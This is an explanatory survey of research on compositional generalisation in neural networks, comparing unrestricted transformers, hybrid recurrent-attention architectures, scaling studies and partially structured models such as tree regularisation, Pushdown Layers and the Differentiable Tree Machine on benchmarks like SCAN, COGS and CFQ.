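On SLOG's questions about the direct object of verbs like "give" and "award", T5 got 98.5% right, compared with 29.4% for the AM parser and 0% for Wei's rule-free system. When the missing object belonged to a verb in a subordinate clause, as in "What did Emma like that Andrew dusted?", T5 got 24.9% right and both structured systems got none. Wei attributes the AM parser's zero to its operations, which cannot pass a missing object across a clause boundary.

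T5's pretraining data included a great many English questions, while SLOG's training data contain none. A transformer trained on SLOG alone got only 16% in the first category, and T5 did much worse than the AM parser overall. But the main reason for leaving the architecture unrestricted is that more data can make up for gaps in a network's training, whereas no amount of data helps a system whose operations cannot produce the right answer.

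### The expressivity thesis

*Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) adopts the *expressivity thesis*, which William Merrill formulated in 2025, as a design principle. The thesis is that an architecture should be able to represent as many naturally occurring problems as possible, as long as people can still train it at scale. On this view, designers should leave the choice of function to training instead of narrowing the range of functions in advance to help the learner.

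This goes against the older view in machine learning that expressivity and inductive bias trade off against each other. On that view, a learner that can represent many functions can also fit its training data in many wrong ways, which is the shortcut argument again. Merrill and colleagues answer that deep learning is itself biased towards simple functions, which keeps very expressive networks from overfitting. For expressions of the form a + b × c, multiplying and then adding is a much simpler rule than a list of nine hundred stored answers, so a learner with this bias should find the rule even if it could also store the list.

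Networks tend to learn simple rules, but the simplest rule for a particular network may not be the one that carries over correctly to new combinations. In the arithmetic test of Bogin and colleagues, for example, the transformer treated operators differently depending on their positions.

The thesis has two built-in limits. The network must be trainable, so its output must change smoothly with its weights, and signals must reach every layer. It must also suit parallel hardware. A network that could express every problem solvable in polynomial time could not effectively split its work on a long text among many processors, unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. Merrill and colleagues therefore look for designs that gain expressivity without losing parallelism, and they argue the transformer is not the best available.

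### What transformers and recurrent networks each lack

The main example is *state tracking*, which means following a situation as it changes. In the shell game, someone repeatedly swaps cups, and the player must say where the ball is. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and its attention gathers information from many positions at once without being fully sensitive to the order of the swaps. No transformer of fixed depth can solve the game in a single pass with five cups and arbitrarily many swaps, assuming that the problem classes TC⁰ and NC¹ are different. TC⁰ contains problems that circuits of constant depth can solve, while NC¹ allows the depth to grow slowly with the length of the input.

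Recurrent networks read the input in order and update an internal state at each step, so they can follow the swaps. The paper uses a recurrent layer called Gated DeltaNet, whose update multiplies the state by a matrix. In a simplified case with two stored values, the matrix is

I − 2kkᵀ, which for k = (1, −1)/√2 equals [0 1; 1 0]

This matrix exchanges the two values. Without the factor 2 it would be ½[1 1; 1 1], which replaces both values with their average and so erases the difference between them. A recurrent network's state has a fixed size, so it cannot hold a list of unlimited length and look up an item later, whereas attention does this easily.

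Merrill and colleagues combine the two needs in a problem they call *state-based recall*. The input is a long list of bits, five pointers to places in the list, and a series of swaps among the pointers. The answer is the bit the first pointer points to after the swaps. They prove that neither recurrent nor attention layers can solve the problem alone, but a hybrid can, because its recurrent layers can follow the swaps and an attention layer can then fetch the bit. In experiments, the hybrid stayed essentially perfect at every length tested, while both pure networks got worse as the problems grew. A hybrid without the factor 2 fell to 57% accuracy with 128 swaps, where guessing would give 50%.

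They also prove a result about formulas built from "and" and "or", which are as hierarchical as arithmetic. Given enough blank symbols after the input as working space, some hybrid can evaluate any such formula, but no fixed-depth transformer can if the same conjecture holds. A network that follows the formula's tree would only need to pass one truth value up from each part. So for this problem, both camps have reason to think that a plain transformer lacks something, but they differ about the remedy. Proponents of the expressivity thesis recommend adding a kind of layer and never taking access away.

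### Why more expressivity might make training cheaper

It is not obvious why the ability to follow swaps should help a network with ordinary text. Merrill and colleagues offer an explanation that starts from an existing theory, the *quantization model* of Michaud and colleagues (2023). That theory treats language modelling as a long list of separate tasks, each of which a network has either learned or not. The task at rank k turns up with a probability proportional to k^−(α+1), so a few tasks are common and most are rare. The network learns a task once it has seen T tokens (words or pieces of words) that involve it. After D tokens of training, it has learned the tasks down to a rank of about (D/T)^(1/(α+1)). The remaining avoidable error comes from the rarer ones:

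avoidable error ∝ (T/D)^(α/(α+1))

Merrill and colleagues then suppose that a fraction ε of the tasks lies outside what the architecture can express. For those, no compact solution exists, and the network has to approximate one with a large lookup table, which takes more relevant tokens, T′ instead of T. If the network can still learn these tasks fully in the end, the formula becomes

avoidable error ∝ [(1 − ε) T^(α/(α+1)) + ε T′^(α/(α+1))] / D^(α/(α+1))

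Suppose that α is 1, so that the powers are square roots, and that an inexpressible task takes four times as many tokens as an expressible one. With ε at 20%, the bracket is 0.8 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2 times √T. A more expressive architecture with ε at 10% lowers it to 1.1 times √T. The error is inversely proportional to √D, so the second network reaches the same error with (1.1/1.2)² ≈ 84% of the tokens. In a version of the model that also counts weights, inexpressible tasks use more of them, so greater expressivity frees weights for tasks that the network could already express.

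The argument assumes that T stays the same when the architecture becomes more expressive. Researchers who build hierarchy into networks would dispute this, because by the shortcut argument a more expressive network may need more examples to learn the right rule. The theory also concerns the average error on text like the training text, which a network can reduce without getting new combinations right. Merrill and colleagues describe the setting as simplistic and warn against relying on its exact numbers.

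### The comparison at 7 billion weights

To test the thesis at scale, the researchers started from Olmo 3 7B, an open transformer from the Allen Institute for AI. In three out of every four of its layers, attention covers only a window of recent tokens. They replaced these layers with Gated DeltaNet, kept almost everything else the same, and trained the result, Olmo Hybrid, on up to 6 trillion tokens. The hybrid has 7.0 billion weights, compared with 6.8 billion in the original. It matched the original's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, with 49% fewer training tokens, and matched its error on web text with 35% fewer.

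After a second phase of training, the hybrid was ahead in every main area, by 0.8 points in code to 3.6 points in multiple-choice science questions. Before that phase it was behind in code, scoring 17.1% against 19.6%, although executing code is the paper's leading example of what a hybrid can do and a transformer cannot. The gains therefore do not closely match the abilities that, in theory, set hybrids apart from transformers.

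Smaller experiments with matched training data give a cleaner comparison. The researchers trained transformers and hybrids at seven sizes, from 60 million to 1 billion weights, and fitted a formula for error in terms of size and data. The coefficient for data was about 12% lower for the hybrid, with non-overlapping uncertainty ranges. Extrapolating from the fit, they estimate that a transformer needs 1.3 times as many tokens as a hybrid at 1 billion weights, and 1.9 times as many at 70 billion.

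These results are good evidence that hybrids train more efficiently but weaker evidence that expressivity is the reason. Hybrids with Mamba, a recurrent layer that adds no expressivity of the relevant kind, did worse than those with Gated DeltaNet and fell behind the transformer at the largest size, as we would expect if expressivity mattered. But Gated DeltaNet scaled about as well without the factor 2, even though the researchers think removing it makes the layer less expressive. Merrill and colleagues mention more stable training as another possible cause.

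The comparison also provides little evidence about hierarchy. A recurrent layer's state depends on everything before the current word, and the attention layers still have access to all earlier positions, so no phrase in Olmo Hybrid has a vector that depends only on its own words. The experiment tests whether adding expressivity helps, but it includes no network with restricted access to context.

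### Scaling up without any built-in structure

Training still has to find a rule that covers new combinations. Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, tested whether scale alone is enough for this. They used the multilayer perceptron, one of the simplest neural networks. Each of its layers computes weighted sums of its inputs and sets negative results to zero, an operation called ReLU.

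Their tasks are functions assembled from a stock of M modules, each of which is a matrix Θₖ. A task picks up to K of them, gives each a strength zₖ between 0.5 and 1, and adds them up:

f(x) = Ω ReLU(Σₖ zₖ Θₖ x)

Ω is another matrix that all tasks share. There are 560 ways to choose three of the 16 modules, and each chosen module can have one of six strengths, which makes 120,960 tasks in all. The network receives the input x and a description of the task, and has to produce f(x). The test uses tasks that were missing from training, which in some runs make up as much as 99.9% of the family.

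Generalisation improved as the number of training tasks grew, and the number needed grew more slowly than the family. Given enough tasks, larger networks also did better, which would be surprising if extra capacity mostly went into memorising. Redhardt and colleagues explain this with a theorem. A multilayer perceptron can approximate every task in such a family with a number of neurons that grows only in proportion to M, whereas storing the tasks one by one takes a number that grows exponentially with K. If M doubles from 16 to 32, the general solution needs roughly twice as many neurons at most, while the number of ways to choose three modules rises from 560 to 4,960. The larger the family, the simpler the general rule is compared with storing each task, and the more a preference for simplicity should favour it. The theorem proves that the general solution exists, but whether training must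 find it is still an open question.

The researchers also varied how they described the task to the network. Some descriptions listed the modules directly. Others scrambled the list, or only gave examples of inputs and outputs. All of them led to good generalisation in large enough networks, with R² between 0.95 and 1.00. (R² is the share of the variation in the correct outputs that the network's outputs account for.)

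To see what the successful networks had learned, the researchers trained a *linear decoder*, which predicts the modules and their strengths from weighted sums of the activations in a hidden layer. When the task description consisted of examples, a linear decoder applied to the description failed, with an R² of −0.23, but one applied to the third hidden layer reached 0.90. The network had inferred the parts of the task and represented each in a simple form, although its architecture has no component designed for this. Across networks, decodability closely tracked generalisation. Even when the description simply listed the modules, the networks that failed on new tasks had lost that information in their deeper layers.

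This is the paper's best evidence that an unrestricted network can learn compositional structure from data. However, a decoder only shows that the information is present, not that the network uses it to compute its answer. The tasks are also flat. The modules' contributions are simply added together, and no module takes another's output as input, so the experiments test systematic generalisation without nesting.

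Redhardt and colleagues found that generalisation requires a training set in which every module appears and no group of modules appears only with one another. If modules 1 to 8 never occur in the same task as modules 9 to 16, different families of tasks produce identical training data, and no learner of any design can tell from the data which family is correct. A few very common modules did no harm, but rare ones lowered the scores. Redhardt and colleagues also concede that architecture affects how much data a network needs, since transformers scaled better than multilayer perceptrons.

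### Quantity and coverage

Experiments with images can vary the amount of training data separately from its variety. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) trained an image network to recognise two properties at once, such as colour and shape. The training images combined each value of one property with only some values of the other. With three values per property and two combinations for each value, accuracy was 27 to 95 percentage points lower on the remaining combinations than on familiar ones. In a version with only one combination for each value, accuracy still dropped by 60 to 80 points with four times as many images.

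That last result is not very surprising. If every red object in training is a square and every square is red, the images contain nothing that separates the two properties, and more of the same images cannot help. This is an extreme case of the isolated groups that Redhardt and colleagues ruled out. More varied training data did help. When training covered 25% to 75% of the combinations, accuracy on the rest was usually 60% to 80%. Above 75% coverage, it exceeded 90% on most of the datasets.

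Networks that generalised well had *linearly factored* representations, in which the vector for a combination is the sum of one vector for each property. Such a network needs very few combinations. If it has seen a red square, a red circle and a blue circle, it can work out the vector for the blue square:

blue square = blue circle + red square − red circle

Uselis and colleagues prove that two combinations for each value are then enough to classify all the others correctly, if the vectors for the separate values are sufficiently independent. But training produced this structure only when the data were already very varied. They also point out that even LAION-400M, with its 400 million captioned images, contains few or no examples of many plausible pairs, such as a melted apple. Very large collections do help, since the pretrained image models CLIP and DINO did better on unseen combinations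 than a network trained from scratch, though they were far from perfect.

*COGITAO* (Taoudi-Benchekroun, Troyan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of grid puzzles, gives a more pessimistic result. Networks must apply a given sequence of transformations, such as moving every object up and then rotating it, to coloured shapes on a grid. In one setting, training covered three transformations singly and in pairs, except for one pair held out for the test. The best network solved 81% of new puzzles with familiar pairs and 0.1% with the missing one. In four further runs with a different network, a transformer adapted to grids, between 0% and 73% of the answers, depending on the run, matched what a sequence from training would have produced.

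The researchers then tested Redhardt and colleagues' claim that scale helps. Networks with 25 million weights generalised no better than networks with 1 million, and ten times as many puzzles did not close the gap either. Neither change fully tests the claim, because Redhardt and colleagues' networks improved when the number of different tasks grew, and here the number of different sequences stayed at about ten. In an easier version that used only movements in different directions, networks solved between 30% and 51% of the puzzles with unseen pairs. Limited coverage is therefore a plausible explanation of the COGITAO failures, but it is unclear from these experiments whether more transformations would have prevented them.

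### Novel functions and familiar ones

Coverage is not always enough, however, when steps must run one after another. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026), Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences of two to six simple functions applied to a string of letters. In one dataset the functions were six random substitution tables, each replacing every letter with another. They trained on a random 80% of the possible sequences and tested on the rest, so every function occurred in many contexts during training.

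*Direct models*, which had to produce the final string at once, scored exactly 0% on the unseen sequences at every length from two to six. *Step-by-step models*, which also wrote out the string after each function, were nearly perfect. The direct models had fitted their training data completely, but evidently not by applying one table after another. Their failure is hard to reconcile with a general claim that scale and coverage suffice. Redhardt and colleagues' modules all act on the same input, while here each function acts on the result of the previous one.

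Direct models did well on a second dataset, whose functions included sorting a string and taking its most frequent letter. The researchers traced this success to *composition equivalence*, in which different sequences of functions amount to the same overall function. Sorting a string and then taking its most frequent letter gives the same result as doing them in the opposite order, so a model that has learned one sequence can also produce the right output for the other. When the researchers split the data so that no test sequence shared its overall function with a training sequence, accuracy was 4%, compared with 70% when every test sequence had an equivalent in training. Some earlier successes of general-purpose networks on unseen combinations may therefore have involved no recombination.

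The researchers also measured *coverage shift*, which is zero when each function is as common at each position in training as in test, and grows as the two diverge. Accuracy fell steadily as the shift grew, for both direct and step-by-step models. Writing out the steps removes the need to run several functions in one pass, but accuracy still depends on where each function appeared in training.

This also affects the comparisons that favour built-in hierarchy. The transformer that did worse than Grounded Latent Trees on arithmetic was a direct model, and a step-by-step version would have been a stronger competitor. But direct models failed despite full coverage and perfect training scores, as the shortcut argument predicts.

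### Language models on the compositional tests

Early transformers did badly on these tests. *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model* (2026) reports that in 2020 they scored 96–99% on familiar kinds of sentence in COGS, but only 16–35% on its generalisation test. Much larger, pretrained networks have done better, but unevenly. In *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, Fu and Liu (2026) trained two language models from 2024, Llama 3.1 (8 billion weights) and Qwen 2.5 (7 billion), on several of the standard datasets.

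They compared two ways of training. *Supervised fine-tuning* teaches the model to reproduce the correct output token by token. Their alternative adds a phase of reinforcement learning, in which the model produces eight complete outputs for each input and is trained to make the better ones more likely. The scores below are for the simplest reward, which is 1 for an output that exactly matches the correct one and 0 otherwise.

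| Test | Llama, fine-tuning | Llama, with reinforcement learning | Qwen, fine-tuning | Qwen, with reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, longer outputs | 11.9% | 18.5% | 18.4% | 22.7% |
| SCAN, new uses of "turn left" | 69.0% | 71.5% | 78.1% | 79.1% |
| COGS | 81.1% | 83.9% | 82.1% | 83.2% |
| GeoQuery, new structures | 50.4% | 52.5% | 73.7% | 75.3% |
| GeoQuery, longest programs | 43.2% | 45.9% | 28.2% | 32.1% |
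| CFQ, average of compositional splits | 81.1% | 83.1% | 78.7% | 80.5% |

On CFQ, these general-purpose models come within about ten points of LeAR's 90.9% and score about twice as high as the 11-billion-weight T5 that LeAR outperformed in 2021. On COGS, they score about the same as BART did in 2021. They may share BART's weakness on the three structural tests, but the overall averages cannot confirm this. The low scores on longer outputs show that length is still a problem.

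Reinforcement learning helped in every row of the table, without any change to the architecture. Fu and Liu found that models trained only by imitation tended to fall back on output patterns that were common in training. Reinforcement learning mostly raised the accuracy of the model's first answer. When a model could make many attempts, the two kinds of training did about equally well, which suggests that the imitation-trained models could often already produce the correct output but ranked it below a familiar wrong one.

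Specialised systems still score better on the artificial tests. But *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?* (a 2025 paper on SCAN) observes that many near-perfect methods rely on extra generated training data or on drastic changes to the architecture that nobody has shown to work beyond these benchmarks. A general-purpose network needs no new list of operations for each task, and the two models in the table can also do many other things. Both are small by late-2026 standards, so their scores are a poor guide to what the strongest unrestricted networks can do.

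Pretrained models' scores are also hard to interpret, because these datasets have been public for years and developers rarely disclose their training data. A high score may therefore partly reflect memory of the test items or similar ones. Such contamination does not explain low scores, so the 12% to 23% on SCAN's longer outputs is still evidence of a real weakness. Pruthi and colleagues describe a subtler form of contamination, in which the test programs are new but the training set contains others that compute the same functions. When they trained the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 to predict the output of programs from a coding benchmark, accuracy rose substantially if the training set contained such programs and only slightly if it did not.

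When a model writes down the value of each part and then reads it back, it does much of the combining in its own text, so a correct answer is little evidence of whether a single pass through the network composes meanings. Writing out steps is still a strength of general-purpose networks, because a model can use it to get correct answers on any task it can describe in words. It also avoids the limits that fixed depth places on a single pass. However, the model must choose the right steps each time, and nothing in its architecture guarantees that it will.

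The COGITAO puzzles give some idea of how well recent models do this on unfamiliar material. Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues showed several models five worked examples and then a new grid. OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which both reason in text before answering, did best. When one of the examples used the same combination of transformations as the new grid, Gemini solved 35 to 39 of 50 puzzles and o3 solved 18 or 19. When the combination was new, Gemini solved 11 to 14 and o3 at most 4.

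The test was small, with one attempt per puzzle, and newer models have since replaced both of those tested. The models also had to infer from the examples exactly what each transformation does, which is a separate difficulty from combining them. Gemini solved 24 of 50 puzzles with new sequences of three transformations, more than it solved with new pairs, so the number of transformations cannot be the only thing that made the puzzles hard. Some of the held-back pairs may have contained harder transformations.

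## The case for partial restrictions

Unrestricted networks can learn shortcuts, and structured systems such as the AM parser cannot produce some answers at all. Researchers hope to avoid both failures by restricting a network only partly, which makes hierarchical computation more likely but still lets the network compute in other ways when the data require it.

### A penalty for phrases that depend on their surroundings

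The lightest intervention keeps the architecture and changes the training objective. *Sneaking Syntax into Transformer Language Models with Tree Regularization* (Nandi, Manning and Murty, 2025) starts from an ordinary transformer. Training reduces a single number, the *loss*, which measures how badly the model predicts the next word. *Tree regularisation* adds a second number, which falls when phrase vectors depend little on the surrounding words. The method needs a parse tree for each sentence it applies to, which an automatic parser can supply.

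Nandi and colleagues let the vector at word j, hⱼ, stand for any span that ends at j. The vector hᵢ₋₁ then stands for whatever came before a span that starts at i. With all vectors scaled to length 1, they define

orth(x, y) = x − (x · y) y

This is what remains of x after subtracting the part that points in the direction of y. Its length is 0 if the two vectors point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. The independence score of a span from word i to word j is

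SCIN(i, j) = ‖orth(hⱼ, hᵢ₋₁)‖ + ‖orth(hⱼ₊₁, hⱼ)‖

The first term is large when the vector at the end of the span has little in common with what came before. The second is large when the next word's vector has little in common with the span. Splitting a span after word q gives two shorter spans, whose scores add up:

s(i, q, j) = SCIN(i, q) + SCIN(q+1, j)

If the parse tree splits the span after word p, the penalty for the span is

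loss(i, j) = log Σ_q exp s(i, q, j) − s(i, p, j)

This penalty is the negative logarithm of a softmax probability. Grounded Latent Trees weights its split points with the same softmax, but it has to discover the right split, which the parser supplies here. In "he is very happy now", the span "is very happy" should split into "is" and "very happy". If that split scores 2.5 and the other one 1.5, the penalty is log(e^2.5 + e^1.5) − 2.5 ≈ 0.31. With the scores reversed, it would be 1.31. Training minimises the sum of the penalties for all phrases in the tree together with the ordinary loss.

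The restriction is much looser than restricted access. Vectors at right angles need not be independent, because a network could rotate the context's vector by 90 degrees and still use all of its information. Nandi and colleagues chose right angles because they take little computation, whereas a direct test of independence would need several passes through the network. The penalty also covers only a few *attention heads*, the separate sums that a transformer layer computes in parallel. In the main experiment it applied to 2 of 8 heads, at layer 12 of 16, on every tenth training step. The rest of the network is unrestricted. Training takes about 25% longer, but the finished model runs like any other transformer, without a parser.

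The penalty had its largest effect on a small artificial task. To turn "my raven that doesn't sleep does change" into a question, a network must move "does" to the front, not "doesn't", which comes first but belongs to the inner clause. Ordinary four-layer transformers got the first word of the question right in 42.1% of test sentences, averaged over four runs of 500,000 training steps. With the penalty they got 99.6%, and their accuracy settled after about 43,000 steps instead of 460,000. A second task is to put past-tense sentences into the present. In "my quail upon my peacocks remembers her unicorns", for example, the verb has to agree with "quail", not "peacocks". The penalty raised accuracy on this task from 47.2% to 90.4%.

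Nandi and colleagues also tested whether the penalty protects a pretrained model against a shortcut. They fine-tuned Sheared Llama, a language model with 1.3 billion weights, to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then tested it on MoNLI, a set of sentence pairs with negation. Negation reverses the direction of implication, so "the man does not own a mammal" implies "the man does not own a dog". The model scored 50.3% on MoNLI before fine-tuning and 1.9% after fine-tuning without the penalty, as one would expect of a model that had learned to ignore "not". With the penalty, it scored 43.5%. The penalty prevented most of the drop in accuracy, but guessing between MoNLI's two labels gives 50%, so there is no sign that the model learned what negation does.

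### A record of depth beside attention

In *Pushdown Layers*, Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023) give the network an explicit record of the phrase structure so far. Earlier researchers had equipped recurrent networks with stacks, which are memories that release the most recently stored item first. Pushdown Layers adapt this idea to transformers while still allowing parallel training.

The record, called a *stack tape*, has one number for every word read so far. The number counts how many completed phrases, one inside another, contain the word. After "The dog is", the tape reads 1, 1, 0, because "The dog" is complete and "is" still stands alone. The model then predicts the next word, "happy", and also predicts which earlier phrase to join it to. If it joins "happy" to "is" and the result to "The dog", each of the four words is now two levels deep and the tape reads 2, 2, 2, 2. These numbers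 enter the attention scores. When the network processes word k, its score for an earlier word j is

s_kj = K(hⱼ + d_kj) · Q h_k

where K and Q are matrices of learned weights and d_kj is a learned vector for the current depth of word j. Without d_kj, this would be an ordinary attention score. The network can therefore learn to pay less attention to words deep inside a finished phrase, but no word is ever out of reach. The parses come from an automatic parser during training. Afterwards the model has to build its own.

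In the first experiment, six-layer models learned to close nested brackets of 20 types from 100,000 strings nested at most 10 deep. On strings nested 15 to 50 deep, an ordinary transformer chose the correct closing bracket in 40.6% of cases and the model with Pushdown Layers in 68.3%. The ordinary transformer was also trained to predict which phrase to attach each symbol to, so the extra training signal does not explain the difference.

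Both methods have also been tested on English, using 16-layer models trained on BLLIP-LG, a collection of news text with about 42 million tokens. BLiMP contains pairs of minimally different sentences, and a model scores when it gives the grammatical one the higher probability. SyntaxGym checks whether a model assigns low probability in the right places, for example to the last verb in "The painting that the artist deteriorated painted". *Perplexity* measures uncertainty about the next token, and lower is better. A perplexity of 20 corresponds to a choice among 20 equally likely tokens.

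| Model | BLiMP | SyntaxGym | Perplexity on BLLIP-LG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer of Nandi and colleagues | 72.2 | 71.9 | 21.6 |
| The same with tree regularisation | 74.8 | 80.0 | 22.3 |
| Transformer of Murty and colleagues | 70.1 | 69.5 | 20.1 |
| The same with Pushdown Layers | 75.6 | 82.3 | 19.9 |

Transformer Grammars, which enforce the tree by masking, scored 82.5 on SyntaxGym, so the soft record of depth in Pushdown Layers gave about the same benefit as the hard restriction. Murty and colleagues found that, in sentences that begin like "The author that hurt the senators", Pushdown Layers shifted attention away from the misleading noun "senators" when the model predicted "is" or "are". Accuracy on such sentences was close to 80% with Pushdown Layers, compared with less than 60% for the ordinary transformer.

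The choice of trees matters. When Nandi and colleagues supplied random trees instead of real ones, the SyntaxGym score was 71.8, no better than without the penalty, although the BLiMP score still rose to 73.4. *A Systematic Study of Compositional Syntactic Transformer Language Models* (2025) similarly reports that models that generate trees along with the text did much worse on syntactic tests when the trees always branched to the left or always to the right.

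Partial restrictions also let models learn grammar from less data. On parsed Wikipedia text, an ordinary transformer needed over 40 million training tokens to overtake a model with Pushdown Layers trained on 10 million. A transformer trained with tree regularisation on half of BLLIP-LG scored 4.4 points higher on SyntaxGym than an ordinary transformer trained on all of it.

The gains are less certain beyond grammar. The penalty lowered perplexity from 49.1 to 44.6 on the Penn Treebank, a different news collection. But it raised Penn Treebank perplexity from 331.5 to 411.1 when the models were trained on Wikipedia and the parsed sentences for the penalty came from BLLIP-LG. Adding Pushdown Layers to GPT-2 medium, a pretrained model from 2019, raised scores on three of four text classification tasks by a point or less and slightly lowered the fourth. None of the models trained from scratch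 in these studies had more than about a billion weights, so the results provide little evidence on whether the advantage would hold with much more training data.

### Phrase vectors on top of a transformer

Tree regularisation and Pushdown Layers need a parser. *Forming Trees with Treeformers* (Patel and Flanigan, 2023) avoids one by adding a chart like that of Grounded Latent Trees on top of an ordinary transformer encoder, the part of the network that reads the input. The Treeformer fills the chart in the same way, except that it combines the vectors of two parts with one multiplication by a learned matrix and computes no denotations. The decoder, which writes the output, then attends to the vectors of phrases as well as words.

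The model resembles Grounded Latent Trees but differs in an important way, because its chart starts from word vectors that the encoder has already computed from the whole sentence. The vector for "the red cube" can therefore still depend on anything in the sentence. Only the step that combines words into phrases follows a tree, which the network learns from the task alone. Patel and Flanigan also limit phrases to ten words to reduce the number of spans the decoder attends to, for example from 465 to 255 in a 30-word sentence. The ordinary encoder has to handle longer phrases.

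On COGS, the Treeformer raised accuracy from 78.5% to 80.1%. As with BART's 83%, such an average is not evidence that a network can handle new structures. On CoGnition, which tests English-to-Chinese translation with new combinations of familiar words, the Treeformer reduced the share of wrongly translated test phrases from 29.0% to 24.8%, but the best competing system had 16.0%. The Treeformer also did better on ordinary tasks. For German–English translation it scored 35.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, compared with 34.5 for a plain transformer. A transformer with an extra encoder layer scored 34.9 despite being larger than the Treeformer, so added weights alone do not explain the gain.

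Patel and Flanigan also checked 50 German–English translations by hand. Errors about who did what to whom, such as swapping subject and object, fell from seven to two, which is suggestive, but the sample is small. Most of the trees that the Treeformer inferred made no linguistic sense, so any gains did not come from recovering the grammar. It ran at 50 to 60% of the transformer's speed.

### Fixed operations, free choice

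Another compromise is to fix the operations on trees and let a transformer choose which to apply. *Differentiable Tree Operations Promote Compositional Generalization* (Soulos, Hu and colleagues, 2023) introduces the Differentiable Tree Machine, which has three such operations. One returns the left branch of a tree, one returns the right branch, and one joins two trees under a new top node. In the tree ((the dog) slept), taking the left branch and then its right branch gives "dog".

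To train such a system by gradient descent, Soulos and colleagues represent a whole tree as an array of numbers. Each position in the tree has its own vector r, each symbol has a vector f, and the tree is the sum of the products f ⊗ r over all filled positions, where ⊗ multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other. The position vectors are at right angles to each other, so the symbol at any position can be recovered exactly. To take the left branch, the system multiplies the array by a fixed matrix that moves each symbol in that branch up one level and deletes the rest, whatever the symbols are.

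At each step, a transformer layer looks at compressed versions of all the trees in memory and produces weights. The machine writes a new tree to memory:

O = w₁ left(T₁) + w₂ right(T₂) + w₃ (join(T₃, T₄) + s ⊗ r_top)

The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ add up to 1, s is the symbol for the new top node, and each T is a weighted mixture of the trees in memory. The output is the most recent tree after the last step. During training the machine blends operations and trees freely, but by the end it nearly always puts all the weight on one operation and one tree, so people can read its computation as a program. The machine receives its input as a tree and can process trees only in restricted ways, but it is free to choose the steps and learns the program without seeing any correct programs.

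The researchers trained it on 10,000 examples of each of four tasks and compared it with a transformer, a recurrent network and two networks designed for trees. Three of the tasks translate between English sentences and logical forms. On these, the machine scored 100% both on sentences with adjectives it had never seen and on sentences with adjectives in longer strings and new positions in the tree. The competitors scored 0% on the new adjectives and at most 19% on the new structures. One of them, a Tree2Tree LSTM, computes the vector for each node from the vectors of its children, so composing along a tree was not enough to generalise in these ways. On the fourth task, following coded instructions to extract parts of a tree, the machine scored 93 to 94% on the two tests, while the best competitor scored 66% and 74%.

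When Soulos and colleagues let training learn the matrices for the three operations instead of fixing them, accuracy stayed at 99% on new adjectives but fell from 100% to 35% on new structures. When they forced the machine to commit to one choice at every step during training, accuracy was below 10%. The method therefore needs fixed operations but soft choices among them during training. The machine also learned an operation that was not built in. To insert the word "was" in a passive sentence, it took the right branch of a tree that had none, which gave an empty tree, and then joined two empty trees under the new word.

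The original machine only maps trees to trees, and its arrays grow exponentially with the depth of the tree. *Compositional Generalization Across Distributional Shifts with Sparse Tree Operations* (2024) describes a version that stores only the filled positions, each with its number. It can then find the left branch by selecting the even-numbered positions instead of multiplying by a large matrix, and it has about 70 times fewer weights. The paper also tests a wider range of shifts between training and test data: words seen once or never in training, longer outputs, new sentence templates, and the kind of split that CFQ uses.

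The results varied greatly with the kind of shift. On SCAN, the new version scored 99% with words absent from training, 75% on longer outputs and 3% on a CFQ-style split. In a program translation task with unseen words, it scored 61%, against 3% for a competing network. It did worse than transformers on GeoQuery, whose questions came from people. The strength of both machines is moving unfamiliar symbols and branches around correctly. The 3% on SCAN's CFQ-style split is the better measure of systematic generalisation, because all the parts in that test are familiar.

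### Separate calls to a language model

A researcher can also restrict the input to a general-purpose network without changing the network. A program, or the model itself, splits a question into parts and sends each part to the model in a separate call. The answer to each part then cannot depend on text left out of that call.

One version is *least-to-most prompting*, which has the model list simpler subproblems and then solve them in order, with each answer added to the prompt for the next. It scored 99.7% on SCAN with 14 worked examples. SCAN suits it because "walk twice" means the same in every command. CFQ is harder because the meaning of a phrase can depend on the rest of the question, as Drozdov, Schärli and colleagues (2022) explain in *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models*. For example, "a art director" becomes a relation (somebody art-directed a certain film)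 in one question and a type (somebody is an art director) in another.

Drozdov and colleagues therefore have the model translate only complete questions, never bare phrases. Their prompts first lead the model through a parse of the question. The method then uses the parse tree to pick 4 to 35 worked examples that cover as many of the question's parts as possible, and to write a series of complete, simpler questions. For a question about what somebody produced, the series might begin with "What was directed by M3", where M3 stands for a name, and continue with "What was produced by an art director". The model translates these one by one and then the full question. Until that last step, the prompt contains simpler questions and their translations, but not the full question. The structure comes from the model, with the help of handwritten parsing examples.

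With OpenAI's 2022 code model code-davinci-002, this method scored 95.0% on average over CFQ's compositional splits, compared with LeAR's 90.9%. It drew its worked examples from about 1% of the training data. On COGS it scored 99.2%. On a sample of 500 CFQ questions, it scored 94.4%, compared with 87.2% for chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out intermediate steps in one go, and 80.8% for plain examples. The other two methods scored lower even though they could take a vote over 16 answers. The comparison does not isolate the effect of splitting the questions, because the method also used the tree to choose better examples. Drozdov and colleagues also gave the database relations readable names, but this simplification alone does not explain the result, since a T5 model trained on the same simplified data scored about as before.

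In this method the steps share a growing prompt, but more recent systems isolate them. In *Recursive Language Models* (2025), the model chooses how to divide a long input and which sub-calls to make, whereas in many earlier systems people laid out the calls in advance. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a recursive version of GPT-5-mini outperformed the larger GPT-5 on difficult tests with long inputs, at a lower cost per question. The guide links this result to the fact that language models become less accurate as their input grows. This benefit comes from shorter inputs and does not by itself show that the model handles new combinations better.

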